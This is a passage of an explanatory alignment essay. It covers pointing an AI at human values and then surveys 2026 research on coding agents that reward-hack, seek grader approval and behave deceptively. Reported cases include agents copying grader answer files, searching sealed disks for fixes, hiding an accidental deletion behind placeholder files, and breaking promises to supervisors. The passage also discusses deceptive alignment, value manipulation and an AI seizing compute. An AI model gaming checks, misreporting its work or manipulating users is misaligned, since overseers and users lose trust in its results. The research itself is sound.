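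The third example is someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy, and would object to an AI that merely convinced them that ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, the variable refers to nothing, and it is unclear what the AI should do.

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) describes a case where an AI may need to do more than ignore the ghosts people believe in. A community tries to please the ghosts of its ancestors, and explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in those terms. A member who learned that ghosts don't exist might keep the conduct and drop the explanation, keep only some of the conduct, or drop everything the ghosts had justified and live for pleasure and beauty. They might also distrust their first reaction and want help thinking it through. An AI that predicted that reaction and acted on it would be acting before they had thought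 it through.

Other concepts are only partly wrong. People talk about depression as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. Suppose people could understand only the single-condition view and the AI's model contained only the symptoms. The AI shouldn't try to convince people that depression has been cured, but it would plan badly if it adopted their cruder model.

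Demski suggests that the AI should use a model that the person believes tracks depression better than they can themselves, much as they might trust an outstanding psychiatrist. The AI's estimate should track the condition itself, because if the AI aimed to match the person's own estimate, it could succeed by fooling them.

### A list of values, or a pointer to the person

Developers could write down what people value and have an AI pursue that. Such a list is a description goal, and it doesn't protect anything it leaves out. Conitzer's *Ant Aligned Humans*, a chapter for a 2026 volume, imagines humans who serve ants. The narrator helps to kill an anteater and goes home deeply satisfied. Later the ants begin dying in large numbers for no obvious reason. The humans aren't sure they need to respond, so they carry on with their usual tasks while the colonies collapse.

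Longer lists leave fewer gaps, but *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* warns that alignment takes a lot of resources when there are many values, principles and safety terms to satisfy.

The alternative is a pointer goal, "whatever this person wants". Let p be the person and Bind(p, s) the utility function they have in state s. The AI maximises

Σ_t Bind(p, s_t)(s_t).

An AI pointed at a person's values can find out that the person likes music even if the developers forgot about music. Demski calls the reference to the person's values a *compressed pointer*, because a small amount of information directs the AI to something large and complicated. The AI can aim to cooperate with people while knowing very little about them.

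Training might not give an AI the goal "what this person wants", even if developers wanted it to. That goal is simpler than a long list of things the person values, but a network may form concepts of joy, beauty and suffering before it forms a concept of somebody's desires. Its goals could then form around those earlier concepts, leaving it with a list instead of a pointer.

The formula also has the same structure as the goal of an agent that can rewrite its reward function, except that here the function is in a person's head. An AI might change people's values to make them easier to satisfy, which Demski calls the *hard problem of wireheading*. In the easy problem, the AI interferes with its own reward. Suppose someone wants to run a marathon and has a 30% chance of managing it with the AI's help. If the AI could reliably persuade them to want an evening of television instead, and so satisfy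 them 99% of the time, persuasion would score higher under the formula than helping with the marathon.

Scoring the future with today's function works when the AI knows that function, but here it hasn't learned it yet. *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the problem with a drone delivering a sandwich. If the drone assigns equal probability to its owner wanting the sandwich at work and at home, its current mixture of the two goals gives both addresses the same score, so finding out where the owner is has no value by that mixture. For finding out to have value, the drone has to judge the plan by the goal it will have afterwards, but that also makes changing the owner's mind attractive.

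Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied agents in this position. An agent that is learning values already has some, and these can affect how willing it is to learn and whether it manipulates the process. For agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, Armstrong found that the problem has a full solution. The central requirement, in simplified form, is that for every action a,

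Σ_h P(h | a) P(U | h) = P(U).

Here h is a possible history and U is a possible utility function. This means the learning has to be uninfluenceable, as it was for the direct learner in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. Persuading the runner to prefer television would break this rule, and so would an education that predictably changed someone's tastes, even if they were glad of it later.

### Wants that contain "me"

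Developers might avoid pointing an AI at anyone by training it to have the same wants as a person. But if the person thinks "I want a sandwich" and the AI copies that want unchanged, the AI will want a sandwich for itself.

Philosophers call such wants *de se* (about oneself). They differ from wants about a named individual. For example, a woman with amnesia can know that Maya Patel is about to miss a train without realising that she is Maya and should run.

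The same ambiguity could matter on a larger scale. People mostly care about people, and an AI that learned this from their behaviour could represent it in three ways:

| What the AI learns to care about | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| Humans in particular (de re) | Humans |
| Anything with certain qualities (de dicto) | Whoever has most of those qualities, possibly AIs |
| "Us" (de se) | AIs |

Humans favour humans, and arguably the best explanation is that they value "us" rather than humanity as such. Evolution predicts that a species will favour its own kind, whereas it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had considered every species on Earth and happened to choose their own. An AI that faithfully copied human values might therefore look after other AIs.

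The argument is strongest for a system that infers values by copying behaviour. An AI that learns from text has separate words for humans and machines, so it need not confuse them. A pointer to a person also avoids the problem, provided the AI keeps each want attached to its owner and takes "me" to mean the owner. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) notes a version of this problem in proposals for an AI that pursues a person's goals more effectively than they can. An AI with the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves is very different from a person enjoying themselves.

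### Learning the goal by watching

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot play a game with one shared reward function,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

Here a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ represents the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Both aim for a high total reward, so the robot has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason to teach it. The robot's goal is a learned pointer because it refers to whatever θ turns out to be.

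To learn anything, the robot needs a model of how preferences lead to actions. A common choice is

P(a | θ) ∝ e^{βQ(a; θ)},

where Q is how good action a is by the person's preferences and β is how reliably they choose well. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability. Let the wanted drink be worth 1, the other 0, and β = 2. Each time they take tea, the odds that they want tea rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. After three cups, the robot is 99.8% sure. But if the person took tea because the coffee was on a high shelf, and the robot's model leaves out shelves, its near-certainty is misplaced.

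The formula also has a deeper ambiguity, because changing the sign of both β and Q leaves every probability the same. A person who usually gets what they want therefore behaves just like someone with the opposite wants who usually chooses badly. Demski describes Armstrong's result that preferring simple explanations doesn't reliably rule out the reversed one. People often understand each other anyway, so Armstrong suggests giving AI systems some of the assumptions humans make about each other.

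The method also assumes that θ exists and stays the same. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, like training from human feedback, assumes that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. But someone buying their first camera may have no preference about sensor size until a person or an AI explains what it affects. If the explanation shapes the preference, there was no fixed θ for the robot to discover.

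Finally, the game assumes the robot knows which part of the world is the person. Kosoy asks whether an AI that received signals from sensors on someone's muscles would learn a pointer to the muscles or to the sensors.

### An imagined person with unlimited time

Some researchers have tried to locate the person mathematically. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still lists "something to align to" among the ingredients it needs for its research. It wants a precisely defined function, even a slow and impractical one, that scores how good a model's outputs are.

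*Indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a procedure for working out what is good, instead of specifying what is good. *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line version:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned the idea into a mathematical definition. Roughly, the definition starts with recordings of a person's brain and uses simple programs that fit them to define how that person would respond to new situations. It then places the modeled person in a hypothetical virtual environment with enormous computing power and as much time as they need. The process eventually outputs a utility, which the AI tries to maximize. Nobody runs the process, so the AI has to make educated guesses about its result, as it might about a sum too long to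 calculate.

As far as Christiano knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

An AI could manipulate even imagined people. In Demski's example, an AI's goal depends on what an imagined society decides, and the AI gains control of that society. This could happen if the society builds or simulates a program that reasons exactly as the AI does. The program makes the same decisions as the AI, so the AI can choose a policy that makes the program manipulate everyone into adopting a goal that is easy to achieve.

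One answer is that the AI has no influence if the imagined people never listen to it. But people reflecting for centuries with unlimited computers would have good reasons to study AI. In practice, an AI could also become good at acquiring power before it was any good at reasoning about such an abstract definition.

### Finding a file, then asking its owner

Tamsin Leake's proposal starts from a file instead of a brain. Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, describes *question-answer counterfactual intervals* (QACI), which work as follows:

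1. Before the AI starts, a computer generates a random file several gigabytes long. Leake calls such a piece of data a *blob*.
2. A person reads the blob straight away. If it looks like a question, they write an answer in a second file. In reality it will look random.
3. A mathematical definition finds the blob in a model of the world, replaces it with a question, and works out what the person would have answered.
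4. The first question asks for an action that would save the world. Each answer becomes the next question until the person says they have finished and supplies a formula for scoring the AI's actions.

Step 3 needs an exact meaning for "finding" a blob b in a state of the world ω. Leake considers every program f that outputs b when given ω, and adds up their weights. In simplified form, this is

Σ_{f : f(ω) = b} 2^{−K(f)},

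where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f. A program could cheat by ignoring the world and storing a copy of the blob, but each stored bit would halve its weight, and one gigabyte is eight billion bits. The programs that count are therefore short ones that read the blob from the world. Further programs separate the blob from everything else and put the world back together with a different blob in its place.

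Leake says the AI can't choose a question that would trick the person into giving a convenient answer, because it doesn't write the questions. The whole exchange also takes place before the AI's launch. The definition enforces this order by locating the AI through another blob and requiring it to come causally after the answer.

This makes the person's past self the authority. Leake argues that a reasonable person would ask for a future in which people can keep reflecting and choosing, rather than impose their current tastes on everyone forever.

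The hardest part is reading the answer after the world has changed. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* says that a program for extracting the data would return "garbage" in the vast majority of other worlds. The hope is that the cases where it works produce a signal stronger than the noise. Leake and Persson later gave a fuller mathematical version in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, which they believed filled in most of the critical details.

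The AI would be dangerous even if the definition were perfect. Its only goal is to solve a mathematical problem, and Leake says it would take over the world to get more computing power if it could. Developers would have to isolate it so that its chosen action was the only way it could affect anything.

### Finding the person as a program

Vanessa Kosoy's *PreDCA* (precursor detection, classification and assistance) treats people as programs running in the physical world and tries to find the right one, without asking the person anything. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) explains how it would work. Kosoy has since renamed the proposal twice, and it is now called *Computational Superimitation*.

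The AI first needs to know which programs are running. To test a program, it imagines the program outputting 0, and then outputting 1. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, for example because a robot would turn left instead of right, then the program is running somewhere in the world.

- **Detection:** The AI looks for its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who switched it on, a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, and distant aliens that could have invaded Earth.
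- **Classification:** It uses a rough model of what humans are like, and looks for the agent in closest causal contact with it. A user in the same room sees everything the AI outputs, and the AI's camera sees much of what the user does.
- **Assistance:** It infers the user's utility function from what they did before the AI existed, then maximises that. Changing the user afterwards gains nothing.

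To infer a utility function U, the AI balances how well it explains the person's actions against how complicated it is. In bits, the score is roughly

log₂(1/q) − K(U),

where q is the probability that random behaviour would do at least as well by U. In Soto's example, Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. Suppose that the basket held 16 different items and these were the only red ones. A random choice of four would match "pick red things" once in 1,820 tries, which is worth 10.8 bits. If that function takes 5 bits to describe, it scores 5.8. "Pick exactly these four in this order" is a better fit, worth 15.4 bits, but takes about as many bits to describe, so it scores about zero.

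Soto says this helps with the pointers problem, because a person's biases and mistakes don't correspond to physical reality, so including them should make a utility function more complicated. But including a mistake can sometimes make it simpler. Someone who leaves food on graves to please their ancestors behaves like someone who just likes leaving food on graves, and the second description is shorter.

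Kosoy also acknowledges that the AI can presumably infer a person's utility function exactly only if the person already pursues it perfectly, in which case they don't need help. For anyone else, mistakes in the inferred goal could cancel out the benefit of having a more capable agent pursue it.

The objection that has most shaped the proposal is that an AI that favours simple explanations might conclude it is inside a computer simulation, because the simulation is simpler to describe than the real universe. The AI could then mistake whoever ran the simulation for the user. PreDCA would discard hypotheses that contain a hostile precursor, but this requires a reliable way to recognise one. The same theory might rule out such simulations without a filter, but nobody has proved this. Kosoy described the whole protocol as informal in 2023, and wants much more theory and tests on small models before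 anyone builds a superintelligence on it.

### Whether an English phrase is enough

Developers would need none of this if they could write "do what people want" and have an AI understand it. Wentworth's essay led to a long argument about this. One critic said that if an AI understands English, a sentence already picks out the right concept in its world-model. Getting the AI to care about that concept is a separate problem. A person and an alien could agree exactly on what happiness is, and the alien might still not care whether any human was happy.

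Wentworth replied that a model can contain a concept that developers can't use. To use it, they have to know which variables represent it or have some other way to build a training signal from it. The critic objected that what counts as a sufficient pointer would then depend on the listener. A clear sentence would be enough for an alien that obeys every command it understands, but an alien that learns from rewards would need examples, and one that can be changed only through surgery would require a map of its neurons. In Wentworth's view, all three cases require the same kind of specification, one that picks out only what people intend.

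Language models have strengthened the case for using a sentence to point an AI at a person's values. They learn from trillions of words of human writing, and training them to predict those words rewards them for working out what people mean. They can even handle concepts that refer to nothing. For example, an 18th-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat might ask if animals have souls. A helpful answer would address the underlying concern, probably whether animals can suffer, and a good language model can do that without assuming that souls exist.

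*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a 2025 essay by a researcher at Anthropic, gives some support despite its title. It judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned. It also compares the *coherent extrapolated volition* of Claude 3 Opus with that of a typical human (roughly, what each would want if it knew more and had thought for longer) and finds the choice between them close.

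But a phrase in a prompt may stop controlling what a model does if other text in the prompt *jailbreaks* the model, which means getting it to drop its usual behaviour. A concept that a model applies correctly in ordinary cases may also fail under strong optimisation. Image generators produce convincing faces by sampling from what faces are usually like. Programs that instead adjusted an image to maximise a network's "face" score produced strange patterns. An assistant that interprets "make people happy" sensibly is doing something like sampling. A far more capable AI that searched for the world with the highest "happiness" score might find something equally strange.

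So an English phrase seems to be a good pointer for today's ordinary requests. We don't know whether it would remain one for an AI that optimised much harder. The phrase also has to compete with any other goals the model learned in training, which may include a pointer to the training objective itself.

### Retargeting the search

In 2022, Wentworth suggested a more direct way to use a model's concepts, called *retargeting the search*. A capable AI may contain a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for plans that achieve it. If researchers could find both that process and the AI's concept of what people value, they could use the concept as the search's goal. The maze-running mouse from earlier is a very simple precedent, because changing one number in its network often redirected it to a different part of the maze.

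Retargeting a network's search at its concept of human values can't make the goal more precise than that concept. A network learns each concept only as precisely as its training requires, so its concept of human values might be good enough to predict conversations but too vague to guide a powerful search.

The concept could also change as the model learns. Let c be the place in the network where the concept is stored. The search is then maximising

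Σ_t Bind(c, m_t)(s_t),

where m_t is the model at time t. If further training improves the concept, the goal improves with it. But training might also make c represent something else, such as what people say they value, and the search would follow. Researchers could store a copy of the original concept, but the copy would keep all its original faults. It might also stop working, because a pattern of activity has meaning only in relation to the rest of the network, and the rest would have changed.

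A possible remedy is to keep retargeting the search during training, so that the training signal continues to favor improvements to the target concept. But that signal must already specify human values well, and a weak proxy could make the concept worse.

Another suggestion is to keep several candidate concepts and find plans that are acceptable by all of them. Suppose there are two candidates, and each scores plans from 0 to 1:

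| Plan | First candidate | Second candidate | Average | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.505 | −4.61 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | −1.83 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.550 | −1.27 |

If only A and B are available, averaging the scores favours A, which is a disaster if the second candidate is correct. Adding the logarithms of the scores favours B. Judging each plan by its lowest score would also avoid A, but it would rate B and C equally, even though C is better according to one candidate and no worse according to the other. Adding the logarithms favours C over B. With realistic uncertainty there might be far too many candidates to score, although a capable planner already has to deal with an enormous number of possible plans. The method also gives no protection if every candidate is wrong in the same way.

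## Coding agents, their tests and their graders

A *coding agent* is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. In a typical training task, it receives a description of a problem, changes some code, and earns reward if a set of tests passes. Sometimes another model also grades the work. The agent usually understands a description in ordinary English, but its reward comes from the tests and any grader. It could therefore learn to aim for software that does what the description says, for a particular set of tests to pass, or for the approval of whatever grades it.

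Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of any list of numbers. A test file checks that the median of 3, 1, 2 is 2, that the median of 5 alone is 5, and that the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 3. The last test is wrong, since the median is 2.5. The grader is a language model that reads the code and the agent's closing message but doesn't run anything. It rejects code that merely stores the expected answers, and any message in which the agent admits to a failing test, but it often overlooks small errors.

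| Submission | Correct for every list? | All tests pass? | Grader approves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code, and a message explaining that one test is wrong | Yes | No | No |
| A stored list of the three expected answers | No | Yes | No |
| Tidy code that crashes because of a typing error, and a message that all tests passed | No | No | Yes |
| Code that picks the upper of the two middle numbers when the list has an even length | No | Yes | Yes |

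"Software that does what the user described" is a description goal. The other two are pointer goals. If t is the address of the test file and x is the submitted code, "the tests pass" means

Bind(t, s)(x) = pass,

and an agent can also bring this about by changing the contents of t, as some models did with their own reward code. If g is the role of grader and m is the agent's message, approval means

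Bind(g, s)(x, m) = approve.

An agent with this goal will change its behaviour whenever a grader with different preferences takes over the role.

How often an agent cheats doesn't reveal which goal it has. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes *reward hacking* (earning high reward through actions the designers didn't intend) from *reward-seeking* (working out what would earn high reward and acting on that). An agent that considers storing the expected answers, but decides against it only because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it.

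### What training might instil

The idea that training could produce either a goal or a pointer to one is older than coding agents. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered networks that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. They described three ways for such a network to end up doing well in training:

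- *Internalisation*: the network's own goal has come to match the training objective.
- *Pointing*: the network has learned about the training objective as it learns about anything else, and its goal is to satisfy whatever that objective turns out to be.
- *Deception*: the network wants something else, and does well because it expects developers to change it if it does badly.

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger compared these to three Christians. Jesus Christ shares God's aims, Martin Luther wants to do what the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal behaves well because he expects to gain from it.

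Much of the argument about which outcome is likeliest concerns simplicity. Suppose, for illustration, that a full specification of good software takes 10,000 bits and that the network's world-model has a million variables. Picking out one variable takes only about 20 bits, since log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20. If training favours networks that need less information to specify, pointing has an advantage of about 9,980 bits over internalisation. But some unrelated goal might take just as few bits to specify, and a great many goals would give a network a reason to act as if it had the intended one. Hubinger concluded that deception was likely whether the order in which a network learns things matters a lot or hardly at all.

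The 10,000-bit estimate is the weakest part of the case for pointing, because it holds only if the network has to encode its idea of good software a second time. If the world-model already contains that concept, selecting it also takes about 20 bits, just as "strawberry" and "button pressed" could take a learner the same number of bits. The only remaining difference is that a network that points at the training objective follows changes to it, while one that has internalised good software doesn't.

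A pointer also has to be accurate. In Hubinger's analogy, Luther needs the right Bible and the right way of reading it. A coding agent's goal could point to what the tests check, what the grader approves or what the developers intend. As long as these agree, training does not favor any one of them.

The case for expecting deception also has problems. A deceptive network has to work out, on task after task, why it should cooperate, and Hubinger accepted that pressure towards fast computation would count against deception. Critics, including Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, objected to counting goals at all. They pointed out that networks often learn the general pattern in their training data, even though there are far more ways to memorise the data. Nobody can yet measure how long a goal's description is in the terms relevant to a real network, so these arguments haven't settled the question.

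### A swap test for the grader

An experiment can show more than the simplicity arguments if its grader rewards something different from what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used four *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training.

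Simply describing the disagreement in a prompt doesn't work well, because models can recognise it as a test. One model sided with users on the grounds that graders would reward it for choosing users. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed:

1. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, describing an invented world. In this world, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wants double ones.
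2. The researchers trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
3. Both copies did the same coding tasks. The task prompts didn't mention either preference.
4. The researchers compared how often each copy used the style in question.

This is Woodward's procedure with preferences in place of toys. If the model follows the grader, its style should change when the grader's preference does. The documents described only what people and graders wanted, not what AI models did, so the model had no behaviour to copy from them.

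Every set of documents needed two opposed preferences because models draw inferences from a single preference. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, so it adopted the style.

If R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often the model shows feature f when the grader wants f and the other party wants the opposite, the measure is

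Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks and three features of style, Δ rose between the early and late checkpoints when the grader's opponent was users, the leadership or EU law. When the conflict was between two of those other parties, it changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on longer programming exercises.

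Højmark and colleagues then ran the same test on honesty, because quotation marks don't matter much. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the job only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Δ |
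|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% was close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before training on any of the documents. So the belief that graders reward finishing didn't make it much less honest. The belief that graders reward honesty made it far more honest, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished no matter what. The pattern was similar in a test where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

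To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or the leadership, and the measure mostly identified which one each version was trained to please. It failed mainly on the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they learned to edit the tests. On one feature of style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that edited tests. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. The documents had never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught the models something broader than how to edit tests.

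The o3 result comes from a single training run, and mostly from short tasks. The extra training might also have changed more than the model's beliefs, although that wouldn't obviously explain why the late checkpoint responded to the grader so much more than the early one. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not seek reward, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could just mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs. They had to revise their own documents many times before the method worked reliably.

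In Hubinger's terms, the late checkpoint behaved as if its goal pointed at the grader's judgment more than at the developers' intentions. The experiment can't show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle that either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes reasoning that permits nearly any interpretation, because it contains so many layers of guessing what "they" would want the model to think.

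### Why varied training might make it worse

Training on more varied levels helped in CoinRun, but variety doesn't help in the same way when a model's goal is to satisfy its grader. As long as the model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, its regret is zero in every environment, so even minimax regret training would not correct the goal.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how a habit can spread without anyone rewarding it. They arrive at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. Let z be 1 if an attempt shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the factor by which training multiplies the weight of that attempt. In its simplest form, the average of z changes by

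Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average of w and Cov measures how far w and z rise together. Suppose that an agent thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts, that those succeed 60% of the time and the rest 40%, and that each round of training doubles the weight of successes. After one round the habit appears in 11.3% of attempts. If the success rates stayed the same, it would be in the majority after 17 rounds, although the reward never mentioned it. In tests on language models, Soubki and colleagues' estimates closely tracked the measured changes.

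Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a related framework and applies it to the variety of training tasks. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. The rough reason is that 100 rounds of training on one kind of task can strengthen a habit specific to that task 100 times. The same 100 rounds spread over 50 kinds of task strengthen each specific habit only twice, while "work out what the grader wants" can still benefit from all 100. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very improbable.

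The o3 result fits this prediction but doesn't test it, because the checkpoints differed in amount of training and nobody compared varied with uniform training. If the prediction is right, developers face a trade-off, because varied training discourages goals that depend on a coincidence in one environment but may encourage the goal of getting a high score from whatever grader is used.

### How often agents meet the check and miss the task

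Three benchmarks from 2026 counted cases of reward hacking on work that resembles real programming. These counts show more about what agents do than about why they do it.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as searching logs, processing data and making code run faster. Every job had an honest solution as well as shortcuts. In one, the agent had to find certain records in a large log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 came across a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two commands. The output was correct, so a benchmark that scored only the output would have counted this as a success.

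The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the gap. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked ones, too few for small differences between models to mean much. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. In 72% of the cases of cheating, the model explicitly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning, often presenting it as ordinary problem-solving.

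Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, put the shortcut in the data instead. Agents had to build models that predict a number or a label from a table, and could check their score on a public test set as often as they liked. In one task, each row belonged to some entity e, such as a user or a device, and the target was

y = β·x + b_e + noise.

The intended solution is to learn β, which relates the features x to the target. The offset b_e is unrelated to x. The public test had the same entities as the training data, so an agent could score very well on it by looking up each entity's average. These averages were useless on the hidden data, which had new entities.

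Language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. In half the runs, the instructions warned against shortcuts of this kind.

| Agent | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
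| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

Kimi's figure is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Among the runs where it did record experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

The runs without a warning could be excused because the instructions asked the agent to raise the public score. The runs with a warning are harder to excuse, and on average the warning lowered the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it barely changed the rate (55.6% without this step, 56.3% with it). For six of the seven agents, the large majority of cheating runs showed signs that the agent had recognised the problem.

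The agents didn't always cheat when they could, though. A third kind of task contained only random labels, so an honest agent could do no better than 50%. Just 16.3% of those runs counted as reward hacking, although agents often used the test labels while working.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) covers attempts to cheat where none could succeed. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, including Linux, and their real fixes are public. Gui cut off the network, removed all later versions of the code and made the files read-only. Eight models from Chinese developers and Claude Opus 4.8 tried each task three times. Nearly every model went looking for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They searched the project's history for the later fix, then the storage underneath that history, and finally the rest of the disk. Only two tasks, both among the easier ones,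 drew no such attempts. Gui counted nothing Claude did as cheating.

Gui gives no overall rate and defines searching for the answer broadly. The definition includes listing the computer's installed libraries, which an engineer might do for good reasons, and Gui accepts this excuse on one task that involved a broken build. Other cases are much clearer. In one, the model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, that benchmarks often copy a whole project and rewind it, and that the fix might therefore still be there. Gui concludes that models learn this habit in training environments that leak their answers. That's plausible, but Gui studied only models that were already trained.

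### Placeholder files with the old names

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to work through a computer's command line. They checked some test runs of their 9-billion-parameter agent, TMAX-9B. In one, the agent was supposed to extract figures from a set of financial documents and put them in a table, but it accidentally deleted the documents. After a search confirmed that they were gone, it created placeholder files with the same names and filled in the table by hand. It wrote in its reasoning that the evaluation probably checked the final state, but the run scored zero.

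If n is the name of one of the documents, Bind(n, s) returned an invoice before the accident and a placeholder afterwards. A missing file would have caused an error, like the empty spot by the window in the fern example. But the placeholders meant that every name led to a file again, so a user glancing at the folder would have had no reason to suspect a loss.

The agent's remark about the evaluation suggests that it was trying to pass the check. But it had also considered writing a script that would have processed the documents correctly if they still existed, so it may have been trying to come as close to doing the task as it could. Either way, telling the user about the deletion would have been much more helpful. In another run, the agent described its own solution to a code-breaking task as cheating, then submitted it after reasoning that the instructions didn't forbid what it had done.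 That run also scored zero. Ivison and colleagues describe their search as a light check, so these two cases don't show how often such behavior occurs.

### Better checks, and what they leave alone

Protecting files has the strongest evidence behind it. When Thaman restricted what agents could read and change, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, and agents completed just as many tasks. In the log task, the agent solved the problem honestly once the grader's file was out of reach. Gui's results suggest that agents remain inclined to cheat even when they have no opportunity, since agents in a sealed environment still searched for the answer. An ordinary developer's computer is also much harder to seal, and a search of its whole disk could turn up passwords and unrelated projects.

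Hidden tests catch code that fits only the visible ones. On the two BAITBENCH tasks that required predicting a number, every run judged to be reward hacking did worse on the hidden data than on the public test, usually by a wide margin. For the median function, a hidden test with a list of even length would expose code that picks the upper middle number, unless whoever wrote the test made the same mistake. But the tests have to stay hidden, and Gui's agents looked for them, among other things.

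Clearer task descriptions seem to matter less than better checks. Ivison and colleagues had generated 14,601 training tasks with one model, and asked another, GPT 5.6 Sol, to find the main fault in each:

| Verdict | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The check is too weak to require a correct solution | 76.4% |
| The starting files give away the answer or the tests | 10.9% |
| No fault found | 7.7% |
| The instruction contradicts the check | 3.0% |
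| The instruction is ambiguous | 0.2% |

Explicit prohibitions have a mixed record. BAITBENCH's warning cut GPT-5.4's rate by 24 percentage points but had little effect on most of the other models. Gui cites audits in which naming the forbidden sources of answers made coding agents use them less.

The second model then rewrote the faulty checks and starting files where it could, and the researchers dropped the 1,036 faulty tasks it hadn't repaired. An agent trained on the repaired set scored 65.6% on one test of command-line work, compared with 59.8% for an agent trained on the original set. On a harder test the scores were 29.6% and 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Ivison and colleagues think the repairs helped because the agent could rely less on shortcuts, but they didn't measure shortcuts directly or audit the repaired tasks again. The agent they trained on the repaired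 set is TMAX-9B, the one that replaced the deleted documents.

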